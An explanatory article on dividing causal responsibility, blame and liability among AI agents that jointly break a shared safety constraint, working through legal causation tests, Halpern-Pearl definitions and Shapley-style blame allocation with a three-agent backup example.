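# Who answers for a shared safety constraint when several AI agents jointly cause harm

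## What is a shared safety constraint, and why is it unclear who answers for a violation?

A shared safety constraint is a limit on what several agents do together, such as a cap on the total load that a group of machines draws from one power line, or a ban on collisions between robots in a warehouse. The group can break the limit even if each agent's actions would be harmless on their own. Somebody then has to decide how much each agent, or the firm behind it, answers for the harm. Lawyers and philosophers worked on versions of this problem long before AI agents existed, and economists and engineers have since added their own.

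An *agent* is an AI system that chooses its own actions, such as a robot controller or a language model using tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes a language-model agent as running a repeating loop in which it plans a step, acts and observes what happened. Two agents form a multi-agent system when one can affect the other's actions or the information it has, even if they share only a file that both can edit. Few of the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 had connected their agents on purpose, but agents working for different employees could already interact through shared calendars, documents and code.

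An agent's *principal* is the person or firm it acts for. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability do not deter an AI agent as they deter an employee. A principal therefore has to pay any damages.

### Limits on each agent and limits on all of them

A speed limit applies to each car separately, so a police officer can check it by looking at one car. A minimum distance between cars applies to at least two cars together. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has both kinds of constraint. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) includes limits on a robot's torque (the turning force of its motors) and a drone's altitude, which concern a single machine, and a ban on collisions among any of the robots, which concerns the whole team.

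Researchers define such limits in terms of the *joint action*, which is the list of what every agent does at one moment. A *cost* function gives each joint action, in each situation, a number that is zero when nothing unsafe happens and positive otherwise. The *budget* is the highest cost that the designers allow, and a *violation* is a cost above the budget. Some budgets apply to the average cost over many runs, so an occasional run can exceed them. Others apply at every instant, as is normal for a safe distance between vehicles.

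Each agent could answer for its own part of a violation if the team's cost were a sum of separate costs, each depending only on one agent's action. Kushwaha and colleagues note that many safety constraints, including collision avoidance, do not split up this way. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three warehouse robots carrying one large payload past an obstacle. When the payload hits the obstacle, the team gets a single number for how badly it broke the limit, and the number is the same whichever robot was pushing the wrong way. In this case, one robot should have pushed sideways, while the other two were right to keep driving forward. Penalizing all three equally teaches two of them the wrong lesson, and the team ends up stuck.

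### The backup example

In a smaller example, three agents, A, B and C, each store one part of a record, and any two parts are enough to restore it. Each agent can back up its part, at a cost to itself of 35, or skip the backup. If two or more agents skip it, the record is lost, at a cost of 90. The shared constraint is that at most one agent may skip.

| Agents that skip | Spent on backups | Loss of the record | Total cost |
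|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 0 | 105 |
| One | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Two | 35 | 90 | 125 |
| Three | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The total loss is lowest when two agents back up and one does not, and this outcome is also safe. The worst result is a lone backup, because one agent spends 35 and the record is still lost.

The loss of 90 cannot be written as a sum of separate terms, one for each agent. One skipped backup does no harm, so each agent's term for skipping would have to be zero, and the sum would still be zero when two agents skip and the loss is 90. A manager could avoid this problem by replacing the shared limit with a rule that every agent must always back up. That rule is easy to check and keeps the record safe, but it costs 105, which is 35 more than necessary.

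### Why it is hard to say whose fault it was

Suppose B and C skip their backups and A does not. Each skipped backup is then a *but-for cause* of the loss, meaning an action without which the harm would not have happened. If either agent had backed up, there would have been two parts to restore from. Now suppose all three skip. If any one of them had backed up, there would have been only one part, and the record would still be gone. No single skipped backup is then a but-for cause, and each agent's principal can truthfully say that its own agent's backup would have changed nothing.

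This matters outside the example because the but-for test is by far the most common definition of factual cause in the English-speaking legal tradition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. The test runs into problems in three kinds of case.

A harm is *overdetermined* when it would have happened even if any one agent had acted safely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of several assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment. If any one of them had not fired, the victim would still have died. The backup example with three skips is a variant in which no single skip is enough to lose the record, but any two are. The encyclopedia's entry on law describes this same structure and reports that courts impose liability in such cases, whatever the but-for test implies.

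In *preemption*, one action causes an outcome before another action can. For example, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills the dictator, and the second, seeing this, holds fire. The first assassin clearly caused the death. But if the first had not fired, the second would have, and the dictator would still have died, so a simple but-for test wrongly implies that the first assassin did not cause the death.

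An *omission* is a failure to act, as when a gardener does not water the plants and they die. The plants would also have lived if a neighbour had watered them, but only the gardener had a duty to do so. Courts usually impose liability for an omission only if the person had a special reason to act, such as having undertaken to help.

Skipping a backup looks more like the gardener's omission than like firing a shot. When several *acts* overdetermine a harm, courts hold the wrongdoers liable, but when several *omissions* do, courts mostly hold nobody liable, even where each person had a legal duty to act. So the principals of the three agents might owe 90 or nothing, depending on whether a court treats the case as a badly run storage job, which is an act, or as three missing backups, which are omissions.

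Under another approach, from Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), a party is responsible if it could have prevented the harm no matter what the others did. They imagine two factories on a river where 15 kg of pollutant kills the fish. If each factory has 10 kg and both dump it, each could have saved the fish by holding back, so both are responsible. If each has 20 kg and they decide at the same time to dump it, neither could have saved the fish alone, so nobody is responsible for the deaths. Jiang and Naumov call this a *responsibility gap*.

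In the backup example, with all three agents choosing at once, this test is even more lenient than the but-for test. One backup is never enough, so no agent can guarantee that the record survives, and the gap covers every possible loss of the record. When only B and C skip, both are responsible under the but-for test, but neither is under the guarantee test. The guarantee test can also assign responsibility unexpectedly. In a case from *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), a driver stops at a yellow light and collides with the lorry behind. Only the driver in front could have guaranteed that there would be no collision, by driving on, so that driver is responsible and the lorry driver is not. This use of "responsible" is clear and consistent, but an insurer would probably use the word differently.

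Better records would not settle who answers for a violation. Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why an investigation may fail to find the agent that caused a harm: the record may have gaps, the decisive step may be hard to spot in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm grew out of many individually reasonable actions. They call the last case *diffuse causation* and say that one can attribute such a harm only to the participating agents as a group. In the backup example, everyone could agree that a perfect log lists three skipped backups and still disagree about who is to blame. One remedy Reid and colleagues suggest is to assign accountability to particular roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding a culprit afterwards. That gives an organisation somebody who answers for the outcome, but it does not show that this person or their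 agent did anything wrong.

### Three ways to own a constraint

Part of the confusion comes from the word "own". Saying that an agent owns a safety constraint can mean that it is to blame for a past violation, that it must make the effort to prevent the next one, or that it must pay the victim (in practice, its principal pays). An agent's *blame share* is the part of a past violation assigned to it, and its *burden share* is the part of the future effort assigned to it. Zheng and colleagues make a similar distinction in robotics. Their method divides up responsibility for violations that have already happened in training, while other methods divide up the duty to avoid a collision as the robots move.

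Blame, the burden of prevention and the bill for the harm can fall on different parties. Suppose again that A backs up while B and C skip. By the but-for test, B and C are to blame, and A is not. The cheapest safe plan for next time needs only two backups. Since A already makes one, it may be sensible to have B make the other. A and B would then share the burden equally, although A is blameless, and C would carry none of it despite being to blame. The owner of the record wants 90 in compensation. If B's principal is bankrupt and C's is rich, the owner may seek the whole sum from C's principal, as joint and several liability would allow.

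How much this matters depends on who runs the agents. If one firm runs all three, it pays whichever agent was at fault, and only the engineering questions remain of which agent to correct and which should do the backups from now on. If three firms run them, the answers also affect who pays. The facts are harder to establish too, since each firm may see only its own agent's part. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt describe a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are so scattered among the companies that build and run AI agents that none of them sees the whole risk. Some of those companies fall outside the main legal categories. For example, the makers of the tools that agents use often count as neither model providers nor system providers under the European Union's AI Act. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and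 colleagues expect the same problem in large networks of agents, and add that harmful group behaviour may not be predictable from knowledge of the individual agents.

Having several owners can also be an advantage. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes a company whose factories dump a pollutant into three lakes. At first a single AI agent directs all the factories. It could always have spread the pollutant evenly, so it is responsible whenever the fish die. The company then divides the factories among three agents so that two of them can each stop the harm at the last stage. Both are responsible if they fail to, which makes it harder to blame one agent, but a single faulty agent can no longer kill the fish on its own.

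### What each agent has reason to do

Dividing up the blame does not by itself make agents careful. Whether an agent takes care depends on what it gains or loses by doing so, given what the others do. The standard tool for analyzing this is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Self-interested agents can settle into an equilibrium even if its outcome is bad.

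When all three agents skip the backup, an agent that alone switches to backing up spends 35, and the record is still lost. It has no reason to switch unless doing so also reduces what it must pay for the loss by more than 35. Without such a reduction, all three skipping is a Nash equilibrium. One agent's backup would make no difference to the loss, which both removes each agent's reason to back up and excuses it afterwards.

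In the cheapest safe outcome, A and B back up the record and C skips. C has no reason to change. A could save 35 by skipping too, but then the record would be gone, so A keeps backing up only if its bill for the loss would be at least 35. The same goes for B. If nobody charges the agents for the loss, A and B both do better by skipping, and the record is lost.

Game theorists also study a stricter setting, in which players may choose only actions that satisfy the constraint, given what the others are doing. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) traces the idea to work by Gérard Debreu in 1952 and, for constraints that all players share, by J. B. Rosen in 1965. In the backup example, this rule keeps the record safe because no agent may skip if another already has. But it leaves three equilibria, one for each agent that might skip, and each agent would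 save 35 by being the one that skips.

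## Which agents count as causes of the harm, and to what degree?

When all three agents skip their backups, none of them counts as a cause under the but-for test, because a single backup would not have saved the record. Ferey and Dehez (2016) write in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* that applying the test strictly to such cases leads to paradoxes and violates common sense.

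The simplest fix is to apply the but-for test to sets of actions. If A and B had both backed up, the record would have survived, so their two skips together are a but-for cause. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C. All three skips together are not a but-for cause, because changing two of them is enough and a cause can't include anything unnecessary. This works for the backup example but not for preemption. If a second assassin would have fired had the first held back, saving the victim requires changing what both of them do, so the second assassin counts as part of the cause despite never having fired.

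### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Lawyers have their own fix, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it in detail from 1985 on. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern reconstructs it in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). Under the test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the harm, and the rest of the set would not have been sufficient without it.

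In the backup example, when all three agents skip, A's and B's skips are together sufficient for the loss, but B's alone is not, so A's skip is a cause. By the same argument, B's and C's skips are also causes. When A backs up and the other two skip, B's and C's skips are causes. A's backup is not, because it is not a necessary part of any sufficient set.

Halpern thinks the test fails on preemption. Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can work. Poisoning the tea and drinking it together seem sufficient for death, and drinking it alone does not, so the test counts Claire's poisoning as a cause. Wright replies that the poison counts only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that adding this requirement makes the set of conditions no more sufficient, because someone who has drunk the poison will be dead either way.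 And if a sufficient set has to be complete, it should presumably also include the facts that Pamela was not immune and that nobody had an antidote. The test needs a definition of "sufficient", and Halpern doubts that anyone can give one without a model of what affects what. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) builds a version of the test on such a model and finds conditions under which it agrees with the definition that Halpern and Judea Pearl had proposed.

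### Holding some of the facts fixed

Halpern and Pearl start from a *causal model*, which is a list of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. To find out what would have happened, one sets a variable to a new value by hand and solves the remaining equations. They published two versions of their definition, in 2001 and 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gave a third and simpler one. An action, or a set of actions, is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

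1. The action and the harm both happened.
2. One can choose some other variables, hold them at the values they actually had, change the action, and find that the harm no longer happens.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

If we hold nothing fixed, this is the but-for test applied to sets. The backup example has nothing useful to hold fixed, so the causes are again the three pairs, and each skip is *part of a cause*.

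The second condition matters in cases of preemption. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, so Billy's rock never hits it. The model has variables for whether each person throws, whether each rock hits the bottle, and whether the bottle shatters. The test for Suzy's throw removes it while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If Billy's throw is removed instead, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, whichever actual facts are held fixed, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

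The two earlier versions also allowed other variables to be set to values they never had, which produced odd results. If one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2, the two people who voted for the loser are not causes of the victory. If the ballot also includes a third candidate who gets no votes, those two voters become causes under the earlier versions but not under the modified one.

### The degree of responsibility

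So far, each agent either is a cause (or part of one) or is not. But a voter for the winner seems less responsible for the result in an 11–0 election than in a 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an agent's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent's action decides the outcome. The degree is 0 if the action is not a cause. In the 6–5 election, every winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch first, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

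In the backup example, when three agents skip the backup, A's skip becomes decisive if one of the others backs up instead. So k is 1 and A's degree is 1/2, and the same holds for B and C. When only two agents skip, each skip is already decisive.

| Agents that skip | A's degree | B's degree | C's degree | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

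These degrees do not divide the loss into shares. If an operator charged each principal its agent's degree times the loss of 90, the operator would collect 180 in the first case and 135 in the second. Du and Chen (2026), whose audit system *Audita* computes such degrees for teams of AI agents, warn against reading them as an allocation.

In the table, B's degree of responsibility also falls from 1 to 1/2 when A skips too, although B does the same thing in both cases. In a unanimous vote of 1,001 people, each voter would have a degree of 1/501. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that under a standard principle of American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury.

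The degree of responsibility also does not reflect how much each party contributed. Suppose one person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another leaves 100, and the porch can bear 999. Chockler and Halpern give each person a degree of 1/2, which appears to be a slip. Both should get 1, because removing either load would have saved the porch. They suggest weighting the variables so that the heavier load counts for more, but that would not help in this case. The weights would apply to the other changes needed to make a person's load decisive, and here none are needed.

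### Omissions and what is normal

A causal model represents not doing something as one value of a variable, so omissions are easy to include, but it is hard to limit which ones count as causes. If a gardener lets plants die and a neighbour could have watered them, both are but-for causes with a degree of responsibility of 1, and so is everyone else in the model who could have watered them.

One remedy is to rank situations by how normal they are. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock extended the definition so that a hypothetical situation counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened, and Halpern's 2015 paper applies this extension to the modified version. A gardener's failure to water the plants is still a cause, because watering them is more normal for a gardener than not doing so, but a neighbour's failure is not, because staying at home is more normal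 than coming over to water somebody else's plants. Du and Chen get a similar effect by including an omission as a variable only where an agent had a duty to act, such as a supervisor that should have sent a command to halt.

So assigning responsibility for prevention in advance can change who counts as a cause afterwards, even if the physical events are the same. Suppose the plan was for A and B to back up and for C to skip, but B skips as well. Without the plan, B's and C's skips would equally be causes of the loss. With it, B is in the gardener's position and C is in the neighbour's.

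### Blame depends on what the agent knew

An agent can cause a harm that it had no way of foreseeing. Chockler and Halpern therefore separate responsibility from *blame*, which they define as the degree of responsibility an agent could expect to have, given its beliefs before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

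Suppose that agent C skips its backup, believing that A and B will each skip with probability 1/2, independently. With probability 1/4 both skip, and C's degree of responsibility is 1/2. With probability 1/2 exactly one skips, and C's degree is 1. If neither skips, the record survives and C's degree is 0. C's blame is therefore 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8. If C had been 90% sure that each of the others would make its backup, its blame would be 0.185.

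An agent could therefore escape blame by being badly informed. To address this, Chockler and Halpern allow blame to be assessed using the beliefs the agent ought to have had. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor has no blame according to their own beliefs, but a lot according to the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. The definition works with either set of beliefs, so a court would have to choose which to use.

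The degree of blame also depends on whether one uses beliefs from before or after the harm. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so beforehand the spraying has an average cost of $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that it would not have happened without the spray. Joe's degree of blame is then 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. Joe would pay this in 30% of cases, or $30 on average, which equals the average cost that the spraying adds.

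Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also account for the cost of acting differently, since we don't usually blame someone for not sacrificing their own life to save a stranger. They start with δ, which is how much more likely the harm was under the agent's action than under a given alternative, according to the agent's own beliefs. They multiply δ by (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N, where N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less cost excuses the agent. The *degree of blameworthiness* is the highest result over all the alternatives.

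With the same even odds as before, C expects the record to be lost with probability 3/4 if it skips and 1/4 if it backs up, so δ is 1/2. A backup costs 35. If N is 350, C's blameworthiness is 1/2 × 315/350 = 0.45. If cost were no excuse, it would be 0.5, still less than the 5/8 above. The difference comes from the case where both others skip, because C's degree of responsibility is still 1/2 there even though its skip does not make the loss any more likely.

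Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define *intention*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. An agent that pays to delete the record therefore intends the loss. An agent that skips a backup to save 35 does not, because it would still skip the backup if doing so were harmless.

The remaining gap that matters most for a shared constraint is that a group can cause harm even when each member bears almost no blame. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman overfishes because he is nearly certain that at least ten others will. Each correctly believes that his own overfishing will almost certainly make no difference, so each has a blameworthiness close to zero, though the group plainly killed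 the fish.

Friedenberg and Halpern's solution starts with the blameworthiness of the group. They ask what the fishermen could have brought about by coordinating, such as by installing sensors or lobbying for a cap on catches, and how much money and effort that would have taken, coordination included. The group has a lot of blame if the fishermen could easily have met and agreed, but little if no two of them speak the same language, because coordination would then be nearly impossible. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members with the Shapley value, which averages each member's contribution over all the orders in which the members could join.

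In the backup example, suppose each agent is certain that the other two will skip. None of them is individually blameworthy, but A and B could together have saved the record for 70 plus the cost of a message. If messages are free and N is still 350, the pair's blameworthiness is 280/350, or 0.8. So the excuse "the others would have skipped anyway" is much weaker for agents that share a channel than for agents that could not reach each other. The calculation is difficult to apply because somebody has to estimate what coordination would have cost and how well it would have worked, and Friedenberg and Halpern concede that modelling this in detail may be impossible.

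### When decisions follow one another

In all of these examples, each agent acts only once. Agents in a warehouse or a software project act many times and react to each other. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) show in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the usual definitions go wrong in such cases. The process in their title is a standard model of several agents acting step by step, each seeing only part of the situation. They call what an agent knows at a given step its *information state*.

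In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote into the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard picks the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim lives if we hold fixed that the poison went into the wine and move the antidote there. But the bodyguard could not have saved the victim, because the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine.

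The but-for test has a different problem. An assassin poisons the victim's water at the first opportunity, and would have done it at the second if the first had passed unused. Saving the victim requires changing what the assassin does at both steps. The but-for cause is therefore poisoning the water at the first step and *not* poisoning it at the second, which is absurd.

Triantafyllou and colleagues start with a smallest set of changes that would have averted the harm. An action in this set belongs to the cause only if the agent would have faced the same information state when taking it. The other changes are background conditions, which they call the *contingency*. This leaves only the assassin's choice of the wine as the cause in the first example, and the first poisoning in the second.

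They also found that an agent could lower its own degree of responsibility if the degree depends on the total number of changes needed. An assassin who would have tried only once has a degree of 1, while one who was ready to try again has a degree of 1/2, so an agent could halve its responsibility by preparing a second attempt at the same harm. They fix this by excluding the agent's own later actions in the contingency from the count, which gives both assassins a degree of 1.

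To see how often this matters, they simulated a team version of the card game Goofspiel, in which two agents play against two opponents, and looked for the causes of the agents' failure to win. In at least half of the games where the agents took 12 actions in total, the modified definition wrongly counted two or more actions as part of a cause, and the but-for test wrongly counted three or more. Correcting such errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on the formula. They judged errors by their own rule about information states, so the experiment measures how much the definitions disagree, and the argument that theirs is better rests on the assassins example.

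Some recent papers keep to simpler definitions. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) argues that a test very close to the plain but-for test is enough, given a rich formal description of actions and their effects. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, return to the NESS test and add chance. An agent is responsible if it belongs to a group whose behaviour guaranteed the harm, and the rest of the group would not have guaranteed it alone. They consider two cars approaching a junction in the snow. If neither brakes, a crash is certain and both are responsible. But suppose the first car does not brake, and the second tries to and has a 60% chance of sliding. Nothing guaranteed the crash, so by this yes-or-no test neither car is responsible, including the one that did not brake. Mu and Najib's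 graded measure, which uses probabilities and the Shapley value, assigns some responsibility to the first car.

### The verdict depends on the model

Every definition based on a causal model shares a weakness, which is that its results depend on how someone chooses to build the model. In the rock-throwing case, if the model omits the variables for which rock hit the bottle, Suzy and Billy become interchangeable. Even with those variables included, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if we may suppose that Billy's perfectly accurate throw somehow missed, and 1/2 otherwise.

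The backup example is just as fragile. The log's designers could add a field that is "yes" only when B and C skip and A does not. The record would then be lost if A and B skip, if A and C skip, or if the field is "yes", which restates the same facts in different notation. When all three agents skip, the field is "no". If we hold it at "no" and suppose that A had backed up, the record survives under the equations. A's skip is now a cause by itself, with a degree of 1, while B and C stay at 1/2. Ruling out abnormal situations prevents this change, because a world in which B and C skip, A does not, and the field still reads "no" contradicts the field's definition. But then everyone has to agree on what is abnormal.

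Whether a party counts as a cause can also depend on the options each party has in the model. In an example from Halpern's 2015 paper, two companies dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river where 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the earlier versions, the smaller polluter is also a cause if the larger could have dumped, say, 50 kg, but not if the larger could only have dumped 100 kg or nothing. Halpern is not sure which answer is right, and notes that for legal purposes we would typically want to count both companies as causes.

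Halpern's 2014 paper calls this dependence a feature, because people who disagree about a cause usually disagree about how to describe the situation, and a formal model makes that disagreement explicit. When a drunk 18-year-old dies on a sharp bend, a road engineer may blame the bend and a politician the drinking age. Both answers can be useful for learning from the accident, since the engineer and the politician can each act on their own lesson. The argument is weaker when several firms must settle a single bill, because each will prefer the model in which its own agent matters least. The firms would do better to agree on the variables, and on what counts as normal, before anything goes wrong.

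### How hard the calculation is

Three agents with one two-way choice each produce eight combinations, which can be checked by hand, but 40 such choices produce about a trillion. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is *NP-complete*, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Checking a set of events is harder, because one must also show that no smaller set would do. If every variable has only two values, computing the degree of responsibility adds little work. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values is enough to find k, so a model with 1,000 variables needs about ten rounds, though each round involves solving an NP-hard problem.

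Triantafyllou and colleagues searched exhaustively for causes in their card games, but considered only causes of at most four actions, counting the contingency. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaced the exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search. This method, familiar from game-playing programs, mainly searches the most promising branches.

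## Can the blame be divided into shares that add up?

Charging each principal its agent's degree of responsibility times the loss of 90 would collect too much. Collecting exactly 90 requires blame shares that sum to the loss, a property called *adding up*. Game theorists call it efficiency and economists call it budget balance.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic compared five ways of dividing blame within a team in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), a year before they published their assassin examples. They asked which methods produce shares that add up, and which give an agent a reason to do better. Most of the methods come from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might divide the result.

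### The loss a group could have avoided

All five methods start from the *avoidable loss* Δ(S) of a group of agents S. This is how much smaller the loss would have been if the members of S had taken the best actions they could have taken together, while everyone else did what they actually did. A larger group can avoid at least as much loss as any smaller group inside it, because the extra members could repeat what they actually did.

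In the backup example with three skips, Δ is 0 for any single agent and 90 for any pair or for all three. These figures count only the loss of the record. If they also counted the 35 that each backup costs, a pair could have saved only 90 − 70 = 20, which would then be the amount to divide. Counting only the loss suits an owner who wants compensation, while including the backup costs suits an engineer who wants to know how far the team fell short of its best possible result.

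### Five methods

*Marginal contribution* sets agent i's share to Δ({i}), the loss that the agent could have avoided alone. This is the but-for test expressed as an amount. When all three agents skip, none of them could have avoided any of the loss alone, so each share is 0.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is an agent's average contribution to the loss over all orders in which the agents could join the group. In the order A, B, C, agent A adds nothing to the avoidable loss, B raises it from 0 to 90, and C adds nothing more. Whoever comes second always gets the whole 90. Each agent comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a share of 30. For n agents, the formula is:

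share of i = sum over all groups S without i of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [Δ(S with i) − Δ(S)]

Here |S| is the number of agents in S, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The *Banzhaf index*, from John Banzhaf's work on voting power in the 1960s, uses the same differences but gives every group the same weight, 1/2^(n−1). Agent A could join four groups: nobody, B alone, C alone, or B and C together. A adds 0, 90, 90 and 0 respectively, an average of 45. The formula doesn't guarantee that the shares add up to the total harm, and here they sum to 135.

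*Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as possible without making any group bear more in total than it could have avoided. Formally, it maximizes the sum of the shares, subject to the shares in each group S totalling at most Δ(S). Since each agent alone could have avoided nothing, every share is 0.

Triantafyllou and colleagues devised the fifth method, *average participation*. It goes through every group that has at least one member, splits that group's avoidable loss equally among its *pivotal* members, and averages the results over all 2^n − 1 groups. An agent is pivotal if adding it to at least one group would increase what that group could avoid. Agents that are not pivotal get nothing. For the others:

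share of i = 1/(2^n − 1) × sum over all groups S containing i of Δ(S) / (number of pivotal agents in S)

The backup example has seven groups, and A belongs to four of them. A gets 0 from the group where it is alone, 45 from each of its two pairs and 30 from the group of three. The total is 120, and dividing by seven gives about 17.1.

The table also shows the case where A backs up and only B and C skip. Every method then gives A nothing.

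| Method | Each share, all three skip | Total | B's and C's shares, only they skip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 90 | 180 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 90 | 45 | 90 |
| Banzhaf index | 45 | 135 | 45 | 90 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0 | 0 | 45 (or any other split of 90) | 90 |
| Average participation | 17.1 | 51.4 | 38.6 | 77.1 |

Marginal contribution assigns no blame when three agents skip and a total of twice the loss when two do. Only the Shapley value assigns a total of 90 in both cases. But it also makes B's share depend on what A does. If A backs up, B's share rises from 30 to 45, although B has done nothing different and the owner has lost the same amount.

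### What each method guarantees

Triantafyllou and colleagues checked the methods against a list of properties one might want. In this table, "the loss" means the loss all the agents together could have avoided.

| Property | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares add up to the loss | No | Yes | No | No | Weaker form |
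| Shares never total more than the loss | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No group bears more than it could have avoided | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Equal contributors get equal shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agents that contributed nothing get nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A share depends only on the agent's own contributions, and never falls when they grow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
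| Improving the outcome never raises an agent's own share | Yes | No | No | No | Weaker form |

Max-efficient rationality does not guarantee equal treatment because it can have several solutions. When only B and C skip, assigning all 90 to B and none to C satisfies all of its limits, and so does assigning 45 to each. Someone therefore has to add a tie-breaking rule.

The main argument for the Shapley value is Peyton Young's 1985 proof that it is the only method in which the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and each agent's share depends only on its own contributions and never falls when they grow. Friedenberg and Halpern chose it for their fishermen for this reason. Anyone who accepts those three properties must accept the Shapley value, including its less attractive results. It assigns A 30 when all three skip, although A alone could have avoided nothing.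 It also assigns A and B only 60 between them, although together they could have avoided the whole 90. Friedenberg and Halpern do not insist that the members' shares always sum to their group's blame.

### Why no method can have every property

The last row of the table matters most for safety. Under this property, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call *performance monotonicity*, an agent's blame must not go up if it changes its behaviour and the outcome is at least as good as before. Without it, an agent that acts to avoid blame may have a reason not to intervene in a bad situation.

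They proved that no method can combine performance monotonicity with adding up, equal treatment, and giving nothing to agents that contributed nothing. The backup example is almost enough to show why. If B and C skip, the record is lost whether or not A backs up, so performance monotonicity requires A's blame to be the same either way. If A backs up, it has contributed nothing to the loss and must get no blame, so it must also get none if it skips. The same argument applies to B and C, so when all three skip, the shares sum to 0 instead of 90.

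One could object that this argument treats a useless backup as no better than skipping. Many people would blame A less for having tried, and the Shapley value does reduce A's share from 30 to 0. The published proof avoids this objection by using a real improvement. Two agents each choose action 0, and the team falls 2 short of its best possible result. Either agent could have avoided the whole loss by choosing action 2. Since the shares must add up to the loss and the agents must be treated equally, each gets a share of 1. Now suppose the first agent chooses action 1 instead, which cuts the loss to 1.1 but makes it impossible for the second agent to help. The second agent now contributes nothing to the loss and gets no blame, so the first must bear all 1.1. The first agent's blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though it reduced the loss.

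Something like this could happen in a warehouse. A robot drags a fallen load halfway out of the aisle, but this blocks the only other robot that could have removed it. Fewer deliveries are late than if the load had stayed where it fell, but the first robot is now the only one to blame for the late ones.

Average participation only partly satisfies each property. Its shares sum to the average avoidable loss over all the groups, so they total 51.4 when all three agents skip. It guarantees performance monotonicity only for changes that leave the same agents pivotal. In the half-measure example, the second agent stops being pivotal, so the guarantee doesn't apply, but the method still behaves well, lowering the first agent's share from 1 to about 0.73.

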